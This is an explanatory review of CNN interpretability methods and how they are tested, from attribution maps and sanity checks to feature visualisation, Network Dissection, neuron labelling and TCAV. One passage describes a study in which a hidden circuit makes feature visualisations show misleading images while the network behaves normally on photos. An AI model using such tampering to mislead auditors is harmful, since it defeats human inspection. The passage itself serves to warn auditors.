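$$S(x \text{ blurred by } m) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{roughness}(m)$$

The first term lowers the class score, the second keeps the blurred area small, and the third keeps its outline smooth. Blurring the resulting small region sharply lowers the class score. The method takes a few hundred forward and backward passes, typically fewer runs than RISE, but it requires access to gradients.

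Image classifiers are vulnerable to tiny, carefully designed changes, so optimising an unrestricted mask can lower the score with scattered specks that correspond to nothing in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi guard against this with the roughness term, a coarse mask and small random shifts of the image. The size of the resulting region depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which the user chooses, so its area doesn't measure how much of the image the network used.

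### What people use now

In their 2025 survey, Wan and colleagues consider attribution and perturbation methods the most suitable for producing a heat map of one image from a trained classifier. Grad-CAM and its relatives remain the common choice for a quick look in applied image work such as medical imaging, since they take seconds to run and need only a few lines of code. Occlusion and random masks are the fallback when a user can run a model but can't access its weights. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are now used mostly for comparison.

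LRP has moved furthest from its origins. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used it to find spurious cues in image classifiers and then remove them from the model. Recent work applies it to quite different networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses the epsilon rule, with a fairly large $\epsilon$ of 0.1, on a small network that models a three-variable chaotic system. The resulting maps resemble gradient times input but are smoother. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the basic rule as gradient times input, which avoids division and so needs no $\epsilon$.

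LRP is still difficult to apply to mixed architectures. *A deep learning approach to track eye movements based on events* (2025) combines a CNN with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. LRP code existed for each type alone, but the combination required an implementation from scratch. Integrated gradients needs only the ordinary gradient, so the same few lines of code work on any differentiable model.

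## Testing whether a CNN's attribution map is right

Two attribution methods often give different maps for the same prediction, and we can't check either map directly because we don't know which pixels in a photograph the network relied on. The available tests instead check whether a map has a property that any correct map must have. Some tests take seconds and others require training hundreds of networks, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first.

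### Randomising the weights

An edge detector is a fixed filter with no connection to the network, yet it turns a photo of a bird into an outline that could pass for an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and proposed a test that an edge detector would fail:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
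3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for instance by correlating their pixel rankings.

If an attribution map stays the same after the network's weights are randomised, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test and also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. In a separate experiment, they compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. A large network can memorise such labels but learns nothing about the images from them.

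The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in these tests. Guided backpropagation showed no change however many layers were random. (Part of that result came from a bug. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the code kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't respond to the later layers.)

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird's outline remained visible after many layers were randomised, because both methods multiply by the input. But randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, and the correlation between signed maps fell to about zero. The test should therefore compare the maps both with and without their signs.

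### Why some maps barely depend on the last layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues showed that the problem extends well beyond guided backpropagation. It also affects LRP when the rule passes on only positive contributions, and they proved why it does in this case.

Passing relevance down through a layer amounts to multiplying a vector by a matrix. If the rule keeps only positive contributions, the matrix has no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix

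$$Z = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An explanation for "cat" starts at the top as (1, 0) and one for "dog" as (0, 1):

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers the two directions are almost indistinguishable. The theorem covers any convergent sequence of non-negative matrices, provided that the limit has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. The product of such a sequence approaches the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying this by any starting vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which is always a multiple of $c$. The last layers can then change only the scale of the map, which plotting software usually adjusts anyway. Gradients don't have this problem because their matrices contain negative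 entries, which can keep the two directions distinct.

To test how much this happens in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent random vectors down from the top of VGG-16 and of ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. With nearly every modified rule, the vectors ended up pointing almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked that interaction, DeepLIFT's vectors converged too.

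The result also applies to the mixed LRP recipes, whose lower layers favour positive contributions. When the top layers of VGG-16 were randomised, these maps changed mainly in the brightness of each area, while the fine detail within an area stayed the same. On ResNet-50 the recipe did not solve the problem. LRP users can therefore put some trust in which region is bright for which class, but much less in the sharp contours inside it.

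### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can also fail the test because of the images. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on black, a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, but a correct map for a random network may do the same, because there is nothing else to respond to. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks without this ambiguity. For one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Another task used double images made from two ImageNet photos. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant half for the trained network and both halves for a random one.

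So guided maps contain some information about the network. This is compatible with the finding of Sixt and colleagues, because guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, and training on a new task changes those too. But guided backpropagation still can't reliably separate two classes within one network.

The randomization test can also favor noisy maps because of how it measures similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images are. Two maps of pure noise have an SSIM near zero, so a method that returned noise would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why gradient methods do well. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the test ranked guided backpropagation and LRP below the gradient methods, but the order reversed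 when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of each image.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the top of a network is randomised, because the layers below are intact and channels with large activations tend to dominate the output whatever weights come next. By their formula, if one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of equal size, random weights let the weaker group overtake a positive contribution from the stronger one only about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections carry most of the signal past a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the logits.

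Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should be used as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass, which seems right. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a 2026 paper on learned masks, uses it this way. With all weights randomised, its masks for 100 ImageNet images overlapped the original masks by only 4%. This shows that the method isn't just detecting edges, but not that its masks mark the right pixels.

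### Deleting and inserting pixels

One can test whether the highlighted pixels matter by removing them. A deletion curve shows the class probability as a program removes pixels in order from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1, and that halfway through it is 0.4 with one map and 0.8 with another. The areas under the two curves are 0.45 and 0.65, and the smaller area is better because the important pixels were removed earlier. An insertion curve starts from a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. These areas mean little without a control, so *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) plots a random ranking next to Grad-CAM.

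Deletion measures how particular pixels affect this network's output, which the randomisation test cannot do. Like occlusion, though, it gives the network images unlike any in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

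The score therefore depends on what fills the removed patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that it also depends on the size of the patches and on whether the curve follows the predicted class or the correct one. One current remedy is to average the score over several fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image in its tests on vision transformers. Averaging keeps a method from scoring best just because it suits one fill, but all three fills still produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

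In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised ResNet-34 scored slightly better on the deletion test than random maps, presumably because the architecture alone favours some areas. A small lead over random maps is therefore weak evidence that a map is right, and the randomised network's maps are a stricter control.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the modified images, and measure its accuracy. If the maps identify the informative pixels, accuracy should fall steeply. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. When they removed inputs in the worst possible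 order, with the uninformative ones first, the original model's accuracy fell before any informative inputs were removed, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative inputs began to be removed.

On images, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but squaring the noisy maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, more than a thousand in all, so few users will repeat this test on their own model.

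ROAR also has flaws. It tests a new network, which may use information that the original ignored. If two parts of an image are redundant, accuracy won't drop until both are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map covers a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a hole whose shape can still help the network identify the bird.

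The most damaging objection concerns blur. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photos that use no information about any network:

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but it can't fill in a large hole. ROAR removes pixels in clumps when a map is smooth, so smooth maps have an advantage whether or not they are faithful. To test this, Song and colleagues smoothed the maps of existing methods. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently. A fairer comparison would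 smooth all maps to the same degree first. Without that step, a good ROAR score for a blurry method such as Grad-CAM may be due to the blur.

### Images with a known answer

Removing parts from an image doesn't make it unfamiliar to the network if the training set already contains images with parts missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built such a dataset, *FunnyBirds*, from computer-drawn birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. They removed a random number of parts from half of the training images. One can measure how much a beak matters to a network by rendering the same bird without it and seeing how far the logit falls.

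They then added up the attribution within each part, ranked the parts by their totals, and compared this ranking with the true one. In the table, 0.5 means no correlation between the two rankings and 1 means perfect agreement. The class test checks whether the map for a species gives more weight to the parts typical of that species than the map for a different species does. Guessing would again score 0.5.

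| Method | Part order, VGG-16 | Part order, ResNet-50 | Class test, VGG-16 | Class test, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM was the best method at ordering parts by importance on VGG-16 but was close to chance on ResNet-50, so a method that does well on one architecture may not do well on another. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that can be applied to every network tested. All of them were better at finding the relevant parts than at ordering them. The highest part-order score among all 24 combinations of method and network was 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. The bright areas of a heat map are therefore candidates for the relevant parts, but the brightest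 area isn't necessarily the most important.

BagNet, a CNN that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, scored highest overall. A heat map suits such a network because each part of the image contributes separately. In other networks the parts may interact, and then removing them one at a time only approximates how much each contributes. The bird images are also much simpler than photographs, and Hesse and colleagues recommend using the dataset alongside tests on natural images.

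### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

Many people read a positive score as "more of this would raise the output" and a zero as "this doesn't matter". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for a large group of methods neither reading is safe. A small example shows the reason. Take two networks with a single input,

- $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$
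- $g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. Since $x$ is the only input, completeness gives it a score of 1 in both cases. But raising $x$ slightly above 2 raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$.

The theorem extends this to many inputs and rests on three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.
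- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies outside the range of interest.
- The networks under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

Under these assumptions, for any two behaviours near the image, such as rising and falling, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to tell them apart better than a coin flip. In the worst case, the rule's share of correct answers for one behaviour plus its share for the other is at most 1.

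The guarantee fails only in the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained CNNs on three standard image datasets and used the attributions to predict whether changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, and whether it would change the output much. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input), although the theorem doesn't cover them and they sometimes did well on tabular data. The experiment tested only predictions about single pixels, so it doesn't show that a map is useless for locating an object.

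The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution. The gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change, and integrated gradients still correctly divides up the difference from the baseline, for users who want to know that. Scoring groups of inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups can work. Users can also test a specific hypothesis directly on the network. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, when checking whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. For a suspected hospital marker on an X-ray, editing it out of a few hundred images and comparing the predictions is a better test than any heat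 map.

### Whether maps help people find errors

A map can pass every test above and still be useless to the person looking at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed people the predictions and attribution maps of image classifiers, including some defective ones. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps and relied on the predicted labels instead. Predicted labels are a poor guide to spurious cues, because a network that relies on such a cue can still give the right label nearly every time.

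*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel et al., 2021) found a more mixed result. Over a thousand participants studied a network's predictions, some with attribution maps and some without, and then had to predict its output on new images. Maps helped with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, but they didn't help people understand a network's mistakes on ImageNet. This is probably because maps show which part of an image a prediction is based on. That is enough to reveal that a classifier relies on snow, but it doesn't explain why a network confuses two similar animals when the prediction is based on the animal itself.

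### Where the methods stand in 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a best attribution method, and they still debate what modified backpropagation maps mean. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these maps show the information in the image that the network used, and that it was a mistake to read them as pixel scores. Testing has also spread to other tasks. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) applies deletion to networks that label every pixel, and also measures how much attribution falls outside the region being explained. It found differences in faithfulness that visual inspection did not reveal.

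Since the rankings of attribution methods change with the network, the most informative check is often a small test on one's own model where the right answer is known. A user can paste a marker into most training images of one class, fine-tune a copy of the network on them, and confirm that adding the marker to other images changes the prediction. If a method's maps miss the marker in that copy, the method is unlikely to find an unknown marker in the original network.

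## Finding out what a channel of a CNN responds to

An attribution map highlights a region of an image but doesn't identify the feature the network detected there. To identify the feature, researchers look inside the network, usually at one channel at a time. They can examine the images that activate the channel most, generate an image that activates it even more, or measure how much its activations overlap with regions people have labelled.

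### The most activating images

The easiest method is to run the network over a large set of images, reduce the channel's grid to one number per image (its mean or its maximum), and look at the nine or so images with the highest values. It helps to crop each image to the receptive field of the most active position.

Natural images can't separate properties that usually occur together. If the nine images that activate a channel most strongly are all photos of clocks, the channel may respond to clocks, numerals, circles or just arcs of a certain orientation.

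### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation creates an image by gradient ascent. Starting from random noise, a program computes the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $a(x)$ is usually the channel's mean over all positions. The network's weights stay fixed.

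The choice of $a$ affects the picture. For the edge filter (−1, 1) followed by ReLU, alternating black and white stripes give the highest mean activation, because they contain the most steps from dark to light. A viewer might conclude that the channel detects stripes, although a single edge activates it. Maximising the activation at one position would produce a single edge.

In a deep network, plain gradient ascent tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but means nothing to a person. The standard recipe, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this in two ways:

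- **Regularisation.** Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- **Image parameterisation.** The program adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier representation) instead of individual pixels, scaled so that coarse patterns can grow as easily as fine ones. It also replaces red, green and blue, which tend to rise and fall together in photos, with three uncorrelated colour values.

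An optional diversity term rewards differences among several images optimised together, which can reveal other things the channel responds to.

The result depends on the optimization settings as well as on the channel. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out that researchers tuned most of these settings on one network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Zimmermann et al. had to adjust the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each of the nine networks they compared.

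### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a score. They merged several datasets in which labels mark the pixels belonging to over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The procedure for channel $k$ is:

1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of values exceed.
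2. Enlarge each activation grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k$.
3. For each concept $c$, compare the mask with the labelled region $L_c$ by intersection over union, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

4. Label the channel with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

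This cut-off is low. Suppose the mask covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000, and the two overlap in 80. The IoU is 80/1,920 ≈ 0.042, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of the area where it activates strongly contains no lamps. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off didn't change how networks ranked, but for a particular channel it helps to look at the score as well as the label.

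Network Dissection tested its automatic labels by showing people the image regions that most activated each channel and asking whether the label fitted. For channels that people could interpret, the automatic labels fitted 37% of the time in the first layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, and 71% in the fifth. Labels written by people fitted 82% and 91% of the time in the same layers. Part of the gap arises because the method can only assign labels that are in its dataset.

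Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) tested whether single channels are worth describing by replacing the 256 channels of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them that carried the same information. The number of distinct human concepts matched fell by 80%, so in that network individual channels match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

### Curve detectors

The model case for reading single channels is a 2020 study of ten curve detectors in 3b, one of the earlier layers of InceptionV1. It claimed that each responds to curves of a particular orientation, regardless of colour, brightness or texture, and has no important second function. The researchers tested this in several independent ways:

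| Test | Result | What would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation with a diversity term | Curves every time | Some images of something else |
| Photos from all activation levels | Clear curves at the top, flawed ones lower down, mostly straight lines or no arcs near zero | A different kind of image at medium levels |
| Rotated photos | Each channel responds to a limited range of angles | No effect of rotation |
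| Computer-drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above average | Little response without the rest of the photo |
| Computer-drawn angles | Weaker responses, which grow as the corner is rounded | Responses as strong as those to curves |

Many of the photos that most activate one of the ten, channel 379, show clocks. Before ReLU the computation is linear, so each activation in the previous layer contributes exactly its value times its weight. Feature visualisations of these contributions showed curves at the places in the photos that had activated the channel. (The same weights also reveal how the network builds the detector from earlier layers.)

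The researchers used drawings to vary one property at a time. They drew curves at many combinations of radius and orientation and plotted the activation for each. Channel 379 responded to a wide range of radii but was selective for orientation. Tighter curves activated it over a wider range of angles, as expected, because they contain more orientations (a full circle contains all of them). The plot also had thin streaks where a barely visible change in the curve changed the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve of this orientation" therefore describes the channel's general behaviour well but doesn't predict every response.

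A tuning curve, an idea borrowed from neuroscience, plots a detector's activation against orientation. Each detector's tuning curve has a single peak, and as the orientation changes, one detector's activation falls while the next one's rises. Together the detectors cover the full circle except for some gaps, and channels that respond to two orientations help fill these.

The evidence is weakest for low activations. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Strongly activating images nearly always contained a suitable curve, but the channel is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They explained the rest as noise and faint curves that the sorter had missed, and attribution did reveal such curves in many of the images.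 Still, the hand-sorted photos alone would not have ruled out a second function, which makes the drawings important evidence.

Few channels have been studied this closely, and a quick look can mislead. For example, a channel in the next layer responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, but before the photos were examined, it looked like another curve detector with odd responses at two other angles.

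### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Many channels respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks (described in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, 2026). One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels.

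Each of the three methods can miss a second concept that a channel responds to. If boars activate a channel slightly less than lipstick does, the top nine images may all show lipstick. Gradient ascent may find only one of the two, and Network Dissection keeps only the best label. Looking at a few hundred images from different activation levels is a simple safeguard.

### Visualisations that show something else

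A feature visualisation can also be entirely unrelated to a channel's normal behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. It combines a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, a unit $D$ that responds to donuts, and a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photos and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant $k$, the new unit computes in effect

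$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

If $k = 100$, a photo with $F = 8$ and $D = 1$ makes the first term 0 and the second 8, so $A$ behaves like the feather unit. On a synthetic image the second term is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, so gradient ascent produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a variant of the circuit, they made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. An auditor therefore can't rely on these visualisations when the network's supplier has a reason to hide something.

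They also examined the original InceptionV1, since most networks have not been tampered with. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same channels throughout the network as photos of cats do. They scaled the similarity so that two photos of the same class score 1 and photos of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a visualisation needn't have the colours and textures of a photo, but the mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects.

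Feature visualisation also has a mathematical limit, because a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. For example, $x$ and $x^{10}$ both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.8$ the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the most and least activating inputs isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using feature visualisation to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

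### How well people can predict a channel's response

Someone who understands a channel should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this as a test. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photos activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

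The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photos, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered faster with photos. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photos and about 65% for synthetic images, so the many papers that publish a single picture per channel leave out much of the useful information.

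The test is somewhat biased toward photos, because the new images were also photos. But the comparison is fair for most purposes, since users normally want to know how a network handles photos.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine networks, 767 channels and other units, and more than 130,000 responses. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. People scored around 80% with photos as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet made no difference to how easy it was to interpret.

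Those scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photos were the most extreme in the dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with photos from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photos and came close to chance when they were synthetic, so most of what people learn from top images applies only to other top images.

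In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a control experiment that casts doubt on small differences between networks in this test. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates the channel. Participants still scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 54% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the photo that looked like the least activating references. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% and 80% for these two networks. Subtracting the control scores leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

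The broader finding about capability also held in a different test. Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image, so they couldn't answer by elimination. They tested six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single channels. On a scale where chance is 50, an ordinary classifier scored 86, while four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. How well a model did on other tasks didn't predict its score. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest score.

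### Labels written by language models

InceptionV1 has about 7,000 channels, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of them on people would cost around $25,000. Researchers have therefore automated the labelling. One approach uses a model that represents images and text in the same space, and labels each channel with the text closest to the images that activate it most. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used this approach to sort the channels of a ResNet-50 into categories, and counted 146 related to dogs and 31 related to birds in the last layer.

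Newer methods test labels proposed by a language model. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), the language model is given the labels tried so far with their scores and proposes another. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the new label's score is the channel's mean activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general label based on the best three, and LINE keeps the highest-scoring label. For one channel, the search began with "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting". In about a quarter of cases, the chosen label was not in the initial list of ImageNet classes.

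How good such labels are depends heavily on the measure. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a channel that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label (recall) | Share of images fitting the label that activate the channel (precision) | IoU |
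|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a label fits the top images measures only recall, so a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a channel that responds to only some animals, can get full marks. Testing the channel on pictures generated from the label instead favours labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for a channel that also responds to other animals. This test can also miss unrelated things that a channel responds to. For example, "lipstick" would get full marks for the channel that responds to both lipstick and boars. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five reliably penalised labels that were too broad or too narrow: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

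On ResNet-50, pictures generated from LINE's labels activated the channel more than ordinary photos did about 97% of the time, against 85% to 88% for three earlier methods. But this measure favours narrow labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also used a separate model to score how well each image in a whole dataset matched a channel's label, and correlated those scores with the channel's activation. The correlation averaged only about 0.08, which was still higher than for the other three methods. The matching model may account for some of the shortfall, but a label with such a low correlation is a poor guide to how the channel responds to most images.

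Editing photos is a more direct way to check a channel's label. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image model to remove a volcano from a photo and leave the rest in place, the activation of the channel labelled "volcano" dropped almost to zero. The edits sometimes fail or leave artefacts, so users should inspect the edited photos before rejecting a label.

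## Finding features spread across many channels of a CNN

Looking at one channel at a time works when each feature has its own channel, but many features are spread across several, so finding them means looking for combinations of channels.

### Superposition

To see how superposition works, suppose a layer with two channels stores three features:

| At this position the image shows | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
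|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| A wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Lettering | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can still distinguish all three features. ReLU(c₁ − c₂) is 1 only for fur, ReLU(c₂ − c₁) only for a wheel, and ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1) only for lettering. The scheme fails when fur and a wheel appear at the same position, because the activations are then (1, 1) and the next layer detects lettering. If that rarely happens, the network can represent the third feature with few errors.

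The top images for channel 1 would show fur and lettering, and those for channel 2 would show wheels and lettering, so neither channel responds only to lettering. The lettering feature is the direction (1, 1), meaning that the two channels activate in a 1-to-1 ratio.

Network Dissection found that random mixtures of channels matched far fewer human concepts than individual channels did, so choosing directions at random does not help. Superposition remains a hypothesis in real CNNs because nobody has a list of the stored features to compare with. The methods for finding directions are also the main way to test it.

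### TCAV: directions from example images

Some users already have a concept in mind. They may want to know, for instance, whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" output. For this purpose Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV):

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. Thirty images of a concept were enough in some of their tests.
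2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector $v$, which points from the random images towards the striped ones.
3. For each zebra photo, compute how fast the zebra logit $S$ changes as the layer's activations $a$ move along $v$. This is the directional derivative $v \cdot \partial S/\partial a$.
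4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which the derivative is positive.

With two channels, a gradient of (2, −1) and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so this photo counts towards the score. The score depends only on the sign of each photo's derivative, so a score of 1 can mean a large effect on every photo or a negligible one.

A linear classifier will find some direction between any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

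They also tested TCAV where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on captioned photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photos without captions showed how much it relied on the image. All four relied mainly on the image for cabs, but for cucumbers the main cue varied by network, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who saw attribution maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

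### How TCAV scores mislead

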